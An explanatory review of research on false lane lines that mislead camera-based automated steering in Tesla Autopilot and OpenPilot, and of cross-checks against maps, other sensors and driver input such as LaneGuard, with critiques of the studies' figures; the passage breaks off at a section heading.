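# Protecting automated steering from false lanes by cross-checking with other visual cues, maps and driver input

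## How a false lane steers a car and what a second source can check

Automated lane centering is a driver-assistance function that continuously steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. Tesla, General Motors, Honda, Toyota and Volvo all sell cars with a version of it. It counts as Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation, so a human driver must supervise at all times and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, drives within set limits without a supervising driver. Most lane-centering systems find the lane with a camera behind the windshield.

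If something on the road resembles a lane line, or disturbs the software that looks for lane lines in the camera's images, the software can report a lane that doesn't exist, and the car will steer along it. Someone may have planted the false lane, or light and old paint may have produced it by accident. One family of defenses cross-checks the detected lane against a second source, such as a road map or the edge of the road, before the car acts on it. How much this helps depends on how quickly a false lane moves the car, and on whether the second source can go wrong for the same reason as the first.

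### From the camera frame to the steering wheel

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides the usual design for automated steering into lane detection, lateral control (steering) and actuation. The software first crops each camera frame to the road surface. The lane detector, usually a neural network, then turns the cropped image into two rows of points, one for the left lane line and one for the right. Many detectors also use information from earlier frames, because real lane lines barely change shape from one frame to the next.

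A least-squares fit then draws a smooth curve through each row of points. With a cubic polynomial the curve is

y(d) = c₀ + c₁d + c₂d² + c₃d³

where d is the distance ahead of the car and y is the sideways position of the line at that distance. Near the car the coefficients have plain meanings. c₀ is how far to the side the line lies, c₁ is the angle between the line and the car's heading, and 2c₂ is the curvature, or how sharply the line bends. Averaging the coefficients of the left and right curves gives the center of the lane, and in the simplest design that center is the path the car tries to follow. If only one of the two lines is false, half of its error ends up in the path.

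Next, a controller works out the steering angle that would keep the car on the path. It often uses model predictive control, which simulates the car's motion a short way ahead and picks the steering that best follows the path within the car's physical limits. The system then sends the command to the steering, with a cap on how fast the angle may change. The car moves, the camera takes its next frame from a slightly different place, and the sequence repeats. An error in one frame therefore changes what the camera records in later ones. None of these steps compares the lane with anything outside the camera image.

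### OpenPilot

Most studies of false lanes use OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system from comma.ai. Owners mount a device that resembles a dashcam, and it takes over steering when the driver switches on cruise control. Sato and colleagues chose OpenPilot because it was the only production lane-centering system with public code, and because reviewers had rated its performance close to that of Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise. According to the company's home page, *make driving chill*, more than 30,000 cars now have its devices and more than 350 models are compatible. OpenPilot is still small next to the big carmakers' systems, and Sato and colleagues could not test whether their results apply to Tesla's or GM's.

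The version they mainly studied, 0.7.0 from December 2019, follows the chain above with one addition. Twenty times a second, its network takes in a 512 by 256 pixel image and 512 numbers carried over from the previous frame. It outputs the left lane line, the right lane line, and a predicted path. Each is a line of 192 points spaced one meter apart, with an uncertainty for every point and a confidence score for the whole line, for a total of 1,155 numbers per frame. The system then steers along an average of the predicted path and the lane center, weighted by the confidence scores.

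Newer versions of openpilot no longer steer by lane lines. In the early years, the lines kept the car from drifting, and the predicted path took over only where they were unclear, according to *Autonomy*, an essay by comma's head of autonomy, Harald Schäfer. Steering by the predicted path alone became an option in March 2021 and the default in July 2022. *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022), an independent study that rebuilt part of the system, describes a network that predicts the trajectory directly from camera images. Since version 0.9.6, the network has put out a desired curvature, with no separate planning step after it. According to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.7*, the network also receives its own previous curvature as an input, which makes its steering smoother. In *openpilot 0.11*, released in 2026, a vision network still produces lane lines and road edges,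 but only for display.

Because the lane lines on the screen no longer steer the car, a cross-check has to examine the path or the curvature instead of comparing those lines with a map. The path still comes from camera images, so the underlying exposure remains. The shipped model accepts no route input, so *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had to add one when adapting a recent OpenPilot model for a simulated driving competition. Attacks on version 0.7.0 cannot show whether the newer networks are easier or harder to mislead.

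### How fast the car moves sideways

Suppose a car drives along a straight road at speed v, and a false lane bends its path with curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. The car's heading then turns at the rate κv. (*OpenEMMA* (2024), a driving planner built on a multimodal language model, uses the same step to get headings from predicted speeds and curvatures.) After t seconds the heading has turned by κvt. For small angles the sideways speed is v times that, or κv²t, and adding it up over time gives the sideways movement:

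y = ½κv²t²

This is the formula for distance under constant acceleration, with κv² as the sideways acceleration. Gao and colleagues use the same expression for sideways acceleration to slow their car in bends. If a is the highest sideways acceleration they allow, the speed limit is √(a/κ). On a road that already curves, κ in the distance formula is the difference in curvature between the false bend and the real one.

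At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), a car following a false lane that bends with a radius of two kilometers (κ = 0.0005 per meter) moves 22 centimeters sideways in the first second and 90 centimeters in two. Sato and colleagues calculate the room on each side of the car by subtracting the width of a Toyota RAV4, mirrors included, from standard US lane widths and halving the result. This gives 0.735 meters in a highway lane and 0.285 meters on a narrow local road, so the car touches the highway line after 1.8 seconds. For a driver's reaction time they use 2.5 seconds, the lowest of several official figures, and they expect drivers who have grown used to the automation to be slower. A bend that few people would notice on a highway therefore takes the car to the lane line before an average driver has responded. At half the speed, the same bend would take twice as long to do so.

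The cap on steering changes stops sudden jerks but lets gentle, lasting errors through. OpenPilot may change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second, or 1.25 degrees per camera frame. Sato and colleagues calculate that a single false frame at 72 km/h moves the car less than 0.3 millimeters sideways before the next frame arrives. The formula gives a similar result. In a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 meters and a steering ratio of 15, turning the steering wheel by 1.25 degrees produces a curvature of about 0.00054 per meter, which moves the car 0.27 millimeters sideways in a twentieth of a second. A false lane therefore has to persist over many frames to do harm, and a cross-check can wait for a few of them before it reacts. But the two-kilometer bend in the example requires turning the same car's steering wheel by little more than one degree, ignoring tire slip,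 which the cap allows within a single frame. In the modeled drives of Sato and colleagues, road patches brought the car to its lane line in about 0.9 seconds on average, or 18 frames.

### Where false lanes come from

Stickers on the asphalt can form a false line, and researchers at the Chinese company Tencent got a Tesla to follow white stickers. A patch that looks like an ordinary road repair can have a surface pattern that makes the detector report bent lines, even though the painted lines remain visible. A projector can cast a line of light onto the road and leave no trace once it is switched off. Shadows of barriers or overhead cables sometimes form long, sharp edges along the road. Old markings left after roadworks may still show where the lane used to run.

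Any sensor that measures the road surface can detect false lanes made of paint or tape, but only cameras can detect a shadow or a projected line. The patch exploits the way a particular network processes images, and a human driver looking at the same road can easily find the lane.

### What could serve as a second source

The table lists the main candidates and whether each depends on the same camera or the same lane detector as the lane under test.

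| Second source | What it can check | Shares the camera? | Shares the lane detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road edges and barriers in the same image | Whether the lane follows the road and stays on it | Yes | Often, if one network produces both |
| Other traffic in the same image | Whether other vehicles travel along the lane | Yes | Sometimes, for the same reason |
| Radar or lidar (laser scanning) | Barriers and vehicles; with lidar, also lane markings | No | No |
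| Navigation map | The course of the road, generally without the position of each lane | Only if localization uses the camera | Only if localization uses detected lanes |
| HD map | The position and shape of the lane itself | Only if localization uses the camera | Only if localization uses detected lanes |
| The car's own motion | Whether the lane shifts in the image as the car's movement implies | No | No, but the motion soon follows the false lane |
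| The driver's route | Which branch the car should take | No | No |
| The driver's steering | Whether the driver accepts the path | No | No |

A check that uses the same lane detector as the steering can be fooled by the same false lane. Sato and colleagues fed a false lane into OpenPilot on a real Toyota Camry in ten trials, and the lane departure warning never went off. The warning is meant to sound when a car leaves its lane, but it relied on the same detector to locate the lane. A second detector using the same image would be better, though perhaps not by much. Patches that the researchers designed against one version of OpenPilot's network also worked on two other versions 63% of the time on average.

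Road edges and traffic in the image are more promising checks than a second detection of the lane lines, because a sticker on the asphalt does not move the guardrail or the truck ahead. Using them also requires no extra hardware. But a single network often detects them along with the lane. In OpenPilot 0.11, one vision model outputs the lane lines, the road edges and the car ahead, so whatever disturbs one output may disturb the rest. Agreement between the edges and the lane is better evidence if separate networks detect them, but glare or a dirty lens can still spoil both.

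Lidar doesn't have the camera's problems with light, and it can detect lane markings by how strongly they reflect the laser. It should ignore a shadow, but a strip of reflective tape could plausibly register as a marking on both lidar and camera. Cost has been the main obstacle. Sato and colleagues put the price at $4,000 or more per unit at the time, too much for most cars sold to private buyers, and considered HD maps more feasible to add.

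Maps are a useful second source because they do not depend on how the road looks today. An ordinary navigation map such as OpenStreetMap can reveal a false bend on a straight road, but not a false lane that runs parallel to the real one a meter to the left, because it generally does not record where the lanes are. An HD map, which records lane lines and road edges to within centimeters, can reveal both, but someone has to survey every road and keep the survey current. In the slides for a 2021 talk, Sato and colleagues repeated Tesla's objection that this does not scale, but added that such maps might still be necessary for security.

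A map comparison also can't be more accurate than the car's localization, its estimate of its own position and heading. A heading error of one degree displaces a map line by 87 centimeters at a point 50 meters ahead, more than the whole highway margin. Some localization methods use the lane lines in the camera image to correct the car's sideways position. With these methods, the false lane also shifts the car's estimated position on the map, so the comparison can show no mismatch.

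The car's own motion is measured by gyroscopes, wheel sensors and the steering angle, which a sticker cannot affect. These measurements can expose a lane that jumps half a meter while the car has hardly moved. They are weak against a false lane that starts gently, because the car follows it and the measured motion then matches the lane. The driver is the most independent source in the table. If the driver has entered a route in the navigation system, it shows which way the car should go at a fork. The driver steering against the automation is strong evidence that something is wrong, but it may come too late, given the reaction times above.

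### Raising an alarm, blending and choosing

A system with two sources can use them in different ways. It can raise an alarm when they disagree and leave the next step to the driver or to a cautious fallback, such as slowing down. It can blend them and steer by a weighted average, which is roughly how most sensor fusion works. Or it can steer by one source and discard the other.

Blending the two sources reduces an error without removing it. If the detected lane center is one meter off and the second source is correct, an equal blend is half a meter off. That keeps the car inside a highway lane but puts it over the line on a narrow local road. Blending can also hide the disagreement, because it outputs a single plausible path. Unless the software calculates the difference separately, nobody learns that the sources were a meter apart.

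OpenPilot's weighted average failed in this way in experiments by Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), reported in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*. As the car approached a malicious road patch, the network's confidence in both lane lines fell sharply, so the average shifted toward the predicted path. But the predicted path came from the same network and the same image, and it had bent too, so the car left the middle of the lane.

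The system by Jiao and colleagues raises an alarm when the lane network's confidence drops below a set level. A second network then estimates how uncertain each lane point is, and the system blends a more conservative path into the original one. It also keeps the outputs of the last seven frames, about a third of a second, and picks the one with the highest confidence. But the confidence score is the lane network's rating of its own output, so a false lane reported with high confidence would not set off the alarm.

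### Why a disagreement does not name the culprit

Let x be the true position of the lane center. The lane detector reports x + e₁ and the map comparison gives x + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their errors. The difference between the two reports is the residual:

r = (x + e₁) − (x + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The true position cancels out of the equation. A residual of one meter could therefore come from a detected lane that is one meter too far left and a correct map, or from a correct lane and a map position that is one meter too far right. The residual shows only that at least one source is wrong. In a shared failure, both sources make the same error, so e₁ equals e₂ and the residual is zero, however far the car is from where it should be.

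When the lane and the map disagree, a third source can help show which is wrong. If the map and the lidar agree and the lane differs from both, the lane is probably wrong. This reasoning fails when the agreeing sources share a cause of error, as when lane lines and road edges from one network are both wrong and outnumber a correct map. It also helps to know how each source usually fails. Satellite positioning is less accurate between tall buildings, for example, so a residual there is weaker evidence against the lane than the same residual on an open highway. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses by disturbing the map side of the comparison, so that a system built to choose between sources rejects a correct lane. A system that raises an alarm instead doesn't have to decide which source is wrong, since the driver can look at the road.

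No two sources match exactly, so a check needs a threshold, the residual above which it raises a flag. Sato and colleagues anticipated this problem for HD maps, since errors in the car's position and heading, and ordinary mistakes by the lane detector, produce mismatches even without an attack. A check is usually judged by its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of normal driving it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, since a check that flags everything detects every attack.

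The unit of a false positive rate matters just as much. At 20 frames per second, a rate of 0.1% per frame means 72 flagged frames an hour. If these were spread evenly, the driver would get more than one false alarm a minute, which no driver would tolerate. If they all occurred at one confusing junction, they might amount to a single alarm for the whole drive. Counting by ten-second clip or by drive gives different rates for the same behavior. Detection rates have a similar problem, because a flag raised after the car has crossed the line still counts as a detection unless the study sets a deadline.

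The curvature relation shows roughly how tight the threshold has to be. At 30 meters per second, the gentlest false bend that carries a car 0.735 meters sideways within 2.5 seconds has a curvature of 0.00026 per meter, or a radius of 3.8 kilometers. Curvature that slight is hard to resolve with a navigation map that stores a road as a string of points. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at 0.001 per meter, a radius of one kilometer, to limit false alarms. An adaptive attack, by someone who knows the defense and stays just under its threshold, could still bring the car to the highway lane line in about 1.3 seconds.

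## Tests on real cars that followed false lanes

Three research teams have made production cars steer along lanes that did not exist. One team stuck markings on the ground at a crossroads, one projected light onto the road, and one fed false lane lines directly into the steering software. None of the teams fitted the car with a cross-check. All three cars had other sensors or warning systems, but these did little to stop the cars.

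### Stickers at a crossroads

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes experiments on a Tesla Model S with Autopilot software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had earlier hacked Autopilot's computer, so they could see the camera images that went into the lane detector and the lanes it produced. They needed this access only to study the detector, and the stickers also work on a car that hasn't been hacked.

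A single large network handled most of Autopilot's visual tasks, including lane detection. The software used the detected lanes for lane departure warnings and added them to a virtual map of the surroundings, which the controller used to locate the car. Keen's researchers call this a real-time HD map, but it could not serve as a second source because the software built it from the same camera output, so a false lane would appear in the map too. The software also recorded the position of the road's shoulders, and the car had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but the researchers concluded from the road test that the steering decision relied only on the camera's lanes.

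The researchers first tried to make a real lane line disappear. This took patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and the team judged the detector robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-hidden lines. They then tried to create a false lane, since a detector that accepts fragments of a lane line might also accept marks that aren't part of one. When they added a few tiny marks to a camera image, the software reported a lane with high confidence.

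Jing, Tang and colleagues gave a fuller account of the sticker work in *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021). They automated the search for marks that people would hardly notice but Tesla's detector would report as a strong lane line, and found such marks for all five road images they tried. White stickers on real ground then produced a false lane in both bright and dark conditions.

Jing and colleagues ran the driving test at a crossroads, where the painted lines stop. On the approach, the detector correctly identified the road's center line as the left edge of the lane. It then detected the stickers, and the car swerved left along them. On the far side, it identified the center line as the right edge of the lane, and the car kept driving toward any oncoming traffic. The car had moved 5.1 meters sideways, more than two and a half times its own width, while averaging just over 40 km/h with nobody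 touching the controls. They describe one such crossing and don't say how many attempts they made.

By the end of the swerve, the detector was reporting a real center line, and the car was in a real lane parallel to the road, but on the wrong side. A check comparing the lane's curvature with the road's curvature on a map could have detected the false bend for a few seconds at most, and would have found nothing wrong afterward. Catching the error later would require determining which side of the road the car was on. Keen's researchers similarly said that a car could have ignored the false lane if it had recognized that the lane led into oncoming traffic.

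The lack of real lane lines probably mattered a great deal in Tencent's test. In modeled drives on roads with lane lines, Sato and colleagues compared their road patches with plain white lines drawn over the same area. Over a 12-meter stretch, even the best-placed white lines took OpenPilot out of its lane in only 2.5% of scenarios, against 66% for the patches. Over 36 meters, the figures were 54% and 100%. Tencent's stickers covered less than five meters. The comparison is loose because the two systems have different detectors, but it suggests that a cross-check is most useful against simple stickers where the real markings end. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also reports that drawn lines are less effective than patches, but describes them as the more serious weakness because they are so easy to put down.

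### Tesla's replies and the time a driver has

In a response included in Tencent Keen Security Lab's announcement of the report, Tesla said that the researchers had changed the physical environment around the car and that this was "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot". It added that drivers should always be ready to do so. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla ruled the report ineligible for a bug bounty but praised the effort behind it. The South China Morning Post reported that Elon Musk called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual".

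Tesla fixed a flaw that had let the team take over the steering remotely, but MIT Technology Review noted that this was separate from the problem with the stickers. Jing and colleagues report that Tesla confirmed the stickers' effect on the car, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan to change anything.

Jing and colleagues reply that drivers pay less attention when the car is steering, and that even an attentive driver would react too slowly. They say the 5.1-meter deviation took 0.918 seconds, and cite reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events. If that were right, Tesla's defense would fail for this maneuver no matter what the driver did.

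The figure of 0.918 seconds is not plausible. A car at 40 km/h covers 11.1 meters per second, or 10.2 meters in 0.918 seconds. To move 5.1 meters sideways in that distance, it would have to head 30 degrees away from the direction of the road the entire time, since sin 30° = 0.5. But the car was driving along the road when it met the stickers, so it had to turn first. Dividing 5.1 meters by half of 40 km/h gives exactly the same figure.

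Suppose instead that it starts out parallel to the road and swerves with constant sideways acceleration a. Rearranging the distance formula gives

a = 2y/t² = 2 × 5.1 / 0.918² ≈ 12 m/s²

This acceleration is more than 1.2 times that of gravity, which is more than ordinary tires can sustain on dry asphalt. At a firm but plausible 3 m/s², the car would need about 1.8 seconds to move 5.1 meters, or 2.6 seconds if it also has to straighten out at the end. At 1 m/s², the times are 3.2 and 4.5 seconds. The swerve therefore probably took at least twice as long as Jing and colleagues say. They filmed it, so timing it from the video would have given better evidence than the calculation.

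Their broader point partly holds. In the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds before a driver reacts, a swerve at 3 m/s² moves the car between 2.2 and 2.7 meters, about three times the room it has on either side in a US highway lane. An alert driver could plausibly keep the car from staying in the oncoming lane, but not from entering it. The driver's chances are much better if the swerve is gentler. Tesla is right that the driver can override the system at any moment, but its reply omits how far the car will have moved before the driver reacts.

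### Five proposed defenses, none of them tested

Jing and colleagues propose two changes to the lane detector and three to how the car uses its output. They tested none of the five, so they report no detection or false positive rates.

The first defence is to reject lane lines with odd shapes. An attacker must use marks much smaller than normal lane lines to stay unnoticed, and a false lane that leads somewhere dangerous has to depart from the real ones, for instance with a sharp turn. This check would be cheap because it needs no new hardware. But worn paint also leaves small fragments, and Keen's researchers thought that accepting them made Tesla's detector robust. A minimum size strict enough to exclude the stickers could also exclude real lines on badly kept roads. Sharp turns are a better clue, though many legitimate paths also turn sharply at junctions.

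They also suggest adding images with misleading marks to the detector's training data. This might help against similar stickers, but the car would still have no second source to check the lanes against, and an attacker could look for new marks that the retrained detector still accepts.

Their third proposal is to let other things in the camera image, such as oncoming traffic and pedestrians, influence the steering. A vehicle approaching head-on in the lane ahead is about the clearest sign of a wrong lane that a camera can capture, but it may come late. Two cars each driving at 40 km/h close a gap of 50 meters in 2.3 seconds. On an empty road there is no such sign. Pedestrians seem less informative at a crossroads, where people regularly walk across correct lanes.

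The fourth is to add lidar, radar, sonar and GPS. Jing and colleagues call this sensor fusion, but their example is closer to a cross-check, in which GPS and radar data could show that the car has left its lane or is driving against the traffic. Ordinary GPS can be off by several meters, and the centers of neighboring lanes are about three and a half meters apart, so GPS alone would not reliably distinguish the right lane from the wrong one. GPS and radar would also detect the deviation mainly after it had begun, whereas a check on the lane's shape can work before the car deviates.

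Finally, the car could warn the driver as soon as it detects an abnormal lane line, demand manual control and switch off automatic steering. This depends on the same judgment about shape and leaves the driver little time to respond. In their tests with stickers on the ground, Jing and colleagues recorded the detector's output from 15 meters away. A car at 40 km/h covers that distance in 1.35 seconds, the upper end of the reaction times they cite. If the steering switches off at the moment of the warning, the car may cross the junction with nobody steering. Holding the previous course until the driver responds would be safer on a straight road, but the proposal doesn't discuss this.

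### A lane made of light

A false lane can be a projected image. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues studied "phantoms", projected or displayed images that driver-assistance systems mistake for real things. In the abstract of their first version, listed by IACR (2020) in January 2020, they report that a Tesla Model X steered into the lane of oncoming traffic. Paganini (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, reproduces the team's project page from the same month, which presents a clip of the car crossing a yellow line because of projected lanes.

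The equipment cost a few hundred dollars. According to Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, first published by Ars Technica, an assistant held the projector because local law did not allow a drone. The article says the clip ends with the car's owner braking and taking over after Autopilot had gone in an unsafe direction. The writer thought the owner's intervention was exactly what should happen with a Level 2 system. This is only weak support for Tesla's view that drivers can step in, because the owner was presumably expecting trouble and the car still crossed the line.

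Tesla would not comment on the findings because the researchers had altered the car's configuration by switching on an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers told Threatpost, in *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, that the feature did not affect the steering into the oncoming lane, and that they had left the stop-sign demonstration out of the paper. Jing and colleagues objected that projected lanes work only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice them.

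The Model X had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a flat image. Nassi and colleagues believe that Tesla followed a "better safe than sorry" policy and treated an obstacle detected by the camera as real even if no other sensor confirmed it. This explanation makes sense for a projected pedestrian, because a real pedestrian has depth and should show up on radar, but it does not apply to lanes. Real lane paint is also flat, so radar detects neither real nor false lines and cannot help tell them apart. The team's countermeasure, a camera-based detector called GhostBusters, checks whether objects in the image are real.

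### The road patch and the Toyota Camry

Sato and colleagues tested the sequence from road patch to collision in parts and never drove a car over a patch. They had no private test track, and sticking patches to a public road would have blocked it and endangered others.

For the first part, the team printed a road on paper at one-twelfth scale, put a printed patch on it, and pointed OpenPilot's own camera device at the scene. The software output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the team had designed the patch to produce. Without the patch, it output 0.9 degrees to the right. The effect persisted under twelve lighting conditions, from the equivalent of sunset to an overcast midday. This shows that the patch still works when printed and viewed through a real camera, but the test did not cover a moving camera.

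The team then tested the attack in motion, using a driving simulator. OpenPilot drove toward a patch ten times from each of 18 starting positions in two scenes, and every run ended in a collision with a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck. The simulated patch was 70 meters long, but the printed one represented only 12 meters. A 12-meter patch had succeeded in two-thirds of the team's modeled drives, so the simulator's 100% success rate does not apply to the printed patch.

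The last test used a 2019 Toyota Camry with OpenPilot installed, on a dead-end road at about 45 km/h. The team replaced the lane detector's output with a false lane taken from a simulated drive at the same speed. Cardboard boxes just outside the lane stood in for barriers and oncoming vehicles. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the false lane, five times with its front and five times with its side, and in none of the ten normal runs.

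The simulator could not show whether the car's other safety features would intervene, and this was the reason for using a real car.

| Feature | Supplied by | What happened in the ten runs with a false lane |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departure warning | OpenPilot | Silent, because it used the same lane detector |
| Adaptive cruise control | OpenPilot | No action, because it detected no vehicle ahead to follow |
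| Forward collision warning | Toyota | Warned in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact |
| Automatic emergency braking | Toyota | Never braked |

The collision warning is the most interesting row for designing a cross-check. It came from Toyota's own system, so the false lane could not corrupt it, and it correctly reported danger in half of the runs. But 0.46 seconds of warning was too little to prevent a crash. At 45 km/h, a car travels less than six meters in that time and needs almost ten meters to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so even instant, full braking would only have softened the impact. An independent source helps only if it detects the right problem early enough. The collision warning detects obstacles, and triggers only when the car is about to hit one. Comparing the detected lane with a map could reveal the error while the car is still in its lane.

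Sato and colleagues found in the owner's manual that Toyota's emergency braking is designed to act only when a collision is extremely likely. They also cite a 60% failure rate for such systems in popular cars, but the title of their source refers to pedestrians. Cardboard may also have made braking less likely, because it reflects radar far more weakly than a truck does. The ten runs in which the Camry did not brake for cardboard boxes are therefore weak evidence of how it would have responded to a real truck.

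In the Camry test, the steering, the car's motion and Toyota's safety features were all real, but the false lane was inserted at the detector's output, so it could not respond to what the camera saw as the car moved. The test was therefore not fully closed-loop. It shows what a car does once its software has accepted a false lane, but not how often a real patch would get that far. The tests with the paper road and the modeled drives address that question.

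### Cleaning the image or consulting a map

Sato and colleagues then looked for a defense. To try to destroy the misleading pattern, they started with five methods that alter each camera image before it reaches the lane detector. The methods were JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, adding random noise, blurring, and passing the image through a second network trained to reconstruct normal images. All five can be used with a car's existing camera and without retraining the detector.

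With strong enough settings, each method made the attack fail more often, but the same settings made OpenPilot leave its lane in normal driving. When the team used only settings that kept OpenPilot in its lane on every normal drive, the patches still succeeded 99 to 100% of the time. According to the team, the methods failed because they were meant for faint digital noise that people cannot see, and the dirt pattern on a road patch is large and visible. Blurring an image enough to erase the pattern also erases much of what the detector needs to find real lines. The team tested only these five methods and left open whether retraining the detector on attacked images would work better.

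That result is the main reason they turned to a second source. They prefer HD maps to lidar mostly because companies that build Level 4 cars already make such maps and rely on them heavily. HD maps also commonly include the path through a junction, where no lane lines are painted, so a comparison with one could have exposed the false lane at Tencent's crossroads.

The drawbacks of checking lanes against HD maps are the cost of the surveys and the risk of false alarms. As far as Sato and colleagues knew, production Level 2 systems did not generally use HD maps. By their figures, a localization error of 30 centimeters on a narrow local road is as large as the deviation the check is supposed to prevent, so false alarms could be a serious problem. They did not build a map check, so they could not say whether a workable threshold exists.

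### Frequency, other cars and newer software

Driving a real car can settle whether a false lane misdirects the steering, which images and recordings cannot. The software between the detector and the wheels filters lanes, limits steering changes and smooths the path, and any of these steps might have made a false lane harmless. They did not on the Model S, the Model X or the Camry. The tests on the two Teslas covered the whole chain from the road surface to the wheels, so people outside the company could see the result without knowing how the parts work.

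The tests are much less informative about risk. In each case the researchers chose the place and the false lane, and they were looking for a failure. One crossing and one video clip cannot give a success rate. Even ten collisions in ten runs leave the rate uncertain, because a car that crashed in only 74% of such runs would still produce ten in a row about one time in twenty, and all ten runs used one car on one road. The tests also don't measure how often drivers meet a false lane in ordinary traffic. Nassi and colleagues wrote in early 2020 that nobody had yet encountered a phantom attack outside research, and Tesla made a similar statement in 2019 about its customers and Keen's findings, but neither statement covers false lanes that arise by accident.

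It is also unclear how far the results extend to other cars or newer software. Autopilot version 2018.6.1 is more than eight years old, and OpenPilot has since stopped steering by lane lines. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) tested comma.ai's newer Comma 3X device on a miniature road, using projected strips of light that resemble sunlight between shadows. As the researchers moved the device forward, it first detected the real markings and then switched to the strips, sooner when the strips were brighter. The newer device can therefore still report a false lane, but no car was steering in this test. Finding out whether a car would follow the strips would require measuring its path or steering command.

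## Recorded drives checked against public road maps

Three members of the road-patch team later built a cheaper version of the map check that Sato and colleagues had proposed. *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, by Sato, Wang and colleagues, presented this check, LaneGuard, in February 2024. It needs only an ordinary navigation map and a satellite receiver of the kind in a smartphone. Its accuracy is limited because such a receiver is typically good to within about five meters and navigation routes generally run along the middle of the road.

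### From a route to an alarm

LaneGuard starts from the route that the driver has entered in the navigation system. A routing service returns this route as a list of points, and the software smooths them and joins them into a curve. It then repeats four steps for every camera frame:

1. It estimates the car's heading from the line between its previous position and its current one, because cheap positioning gives no reliable heading.
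2. It converts the route to the car's point of view, with x as the distance straight ahead and y as the distance to the side. The lane detector already reports the lane center in this form.
3. It shifts the route sideways until it passes through the car.
4. It calculates the area between the shifted route and the detected lane center over the first D meters, and raises an alarm if the area exceeds a threshold.

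If R(x) is the sideways position of the shifted route and L(x) that of the detected lane center, the area is

δ = ∫₀ᴰ |R(x) − L(x)| dx

Sato and colleagues set D to 20 meters and ignore everything beyond it, because lane detection is less accurate far ahead. Dividing δ by 20 gives the average gap between the two curves in meters.

The sideways shift makes up for the map's lack of lanes and cancels sideways errors in the satellite position. But the method assumes that the car is still driving normally and pointing along the road when the false lane appears. Once the car starts following a false lane, the shift hides how far it has moved.

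Some geometry shows which errors matter most. Suppose the detected lane center starts g meters to the side of the car, points away from the route at a small angle θ (in radians), and bends away from it with curvature κ. If all three errors go in the same direction, then

δ = gD + ½θD² + κD³/6

When D is 20 meters, a sideways gap of one meter adds 20 m² to the metric, an angle of one degree adds 3.5 m², and a bend with a radius of one kilometer adds 1.3 m². A gentle false bend therefore hardly changes the metric, even though it is enough to take a car out of its lane at highway speed.

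### Eighty simulated attacks

The attacks came from the road-patch study. They used 40 ten-second clips, half from highways and half from local roads. Each clip had one patch designed to push the car left and another to push it right. The software altered the recorded images to match the simulated car's movement. Each simulation began one second before the attack point and lasted two seconds, since a patch needed about one second to take the car out of its lane. The lane detector came from OpenPilot 0.7.0.

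Sato and colleagues tested LaneGuard with routes from OpenStreetMap and Google Maps. For comparison, they replaced the map with two paths that should be close to the truth. One was the path the human driver took in the recording. The other was simulated, using a simple model of the car's motion and the lanes detected without an attack.

| Source of the road's shape | Average δ without attack (m²) | Threshold (m²) | Average δ under attack (m²) | Detection rate |
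|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | 28.6 | 89.8 | 141.1 | 89% |
| Google Maps | 33.1 | 92.3 | 143.1 | 89% |
| Path of the human driver | 28.8 | 74.2 | 141.0 | 85% |
| Simulated path | 43.3 | 125.7 | 142.9 | 76% |

The team concluded from the maps' higher detection rate that a car needs offline map data, because sensor readings taken on the road always contain some error. The comparison with the human path is too small to support that conclusion. Checking against the maps caught 71 of the 80 attacks (89%), and checking against the human path caught 68 (85%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three attacks. The 80 scenarios are not independent, since each clip appears twice, but even if they were, a result of 71 would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 80% to 94%.

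The thresholds also make the results look better than they would be on new attacks. Sato and colleagues chose each threshold to get the best detection rate on these 80 scenarios, then reported the rate on the same scenarios. They must have weighed detection against false alarms, because a threshold of zero would have caught every attack, but they don't explain how. A fairer test would set the threshold on some of the clips and measure detection on the rest.

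The areas are strangely large. An average of 141 m² over 20 meters puts the attacked lane an average of seven meters from the route, or about two lane widths. To produce that area by bending, the lane would need a radius of less than ten meters. Without an attack, the gap still averaged 1.4 meters, equivalent to a heading error of eight degrees, which might come from the crude heading estimate. At 120 km/h the car moves 1.67 meters between frames, so a sideways error of 24 centimeters between two positions turns the estimated heading by eight degrees.

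However, noise in the heading cannot explain the additional 112 m² under attack. When the team printed a patch for its earlier paper road, OpenPilot responded with a steering angle of 24.5 degrees. With a steering ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.7 meters, that gives a bend with a radius of about 95 meters, which adds only 14 m² over 20 meters. The lane detector may have reported lanes far more extreme than the steering could follow. Or the software may have measured the area over more than 20 meters, which would make all the figures in the table more plausible. The calculations here use 20 meters because Sato and colleagues do when they convert areas into average gaps. That choice affects how well LaneGuard would resist a careful attacker.

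### Twelve percent of normal frames

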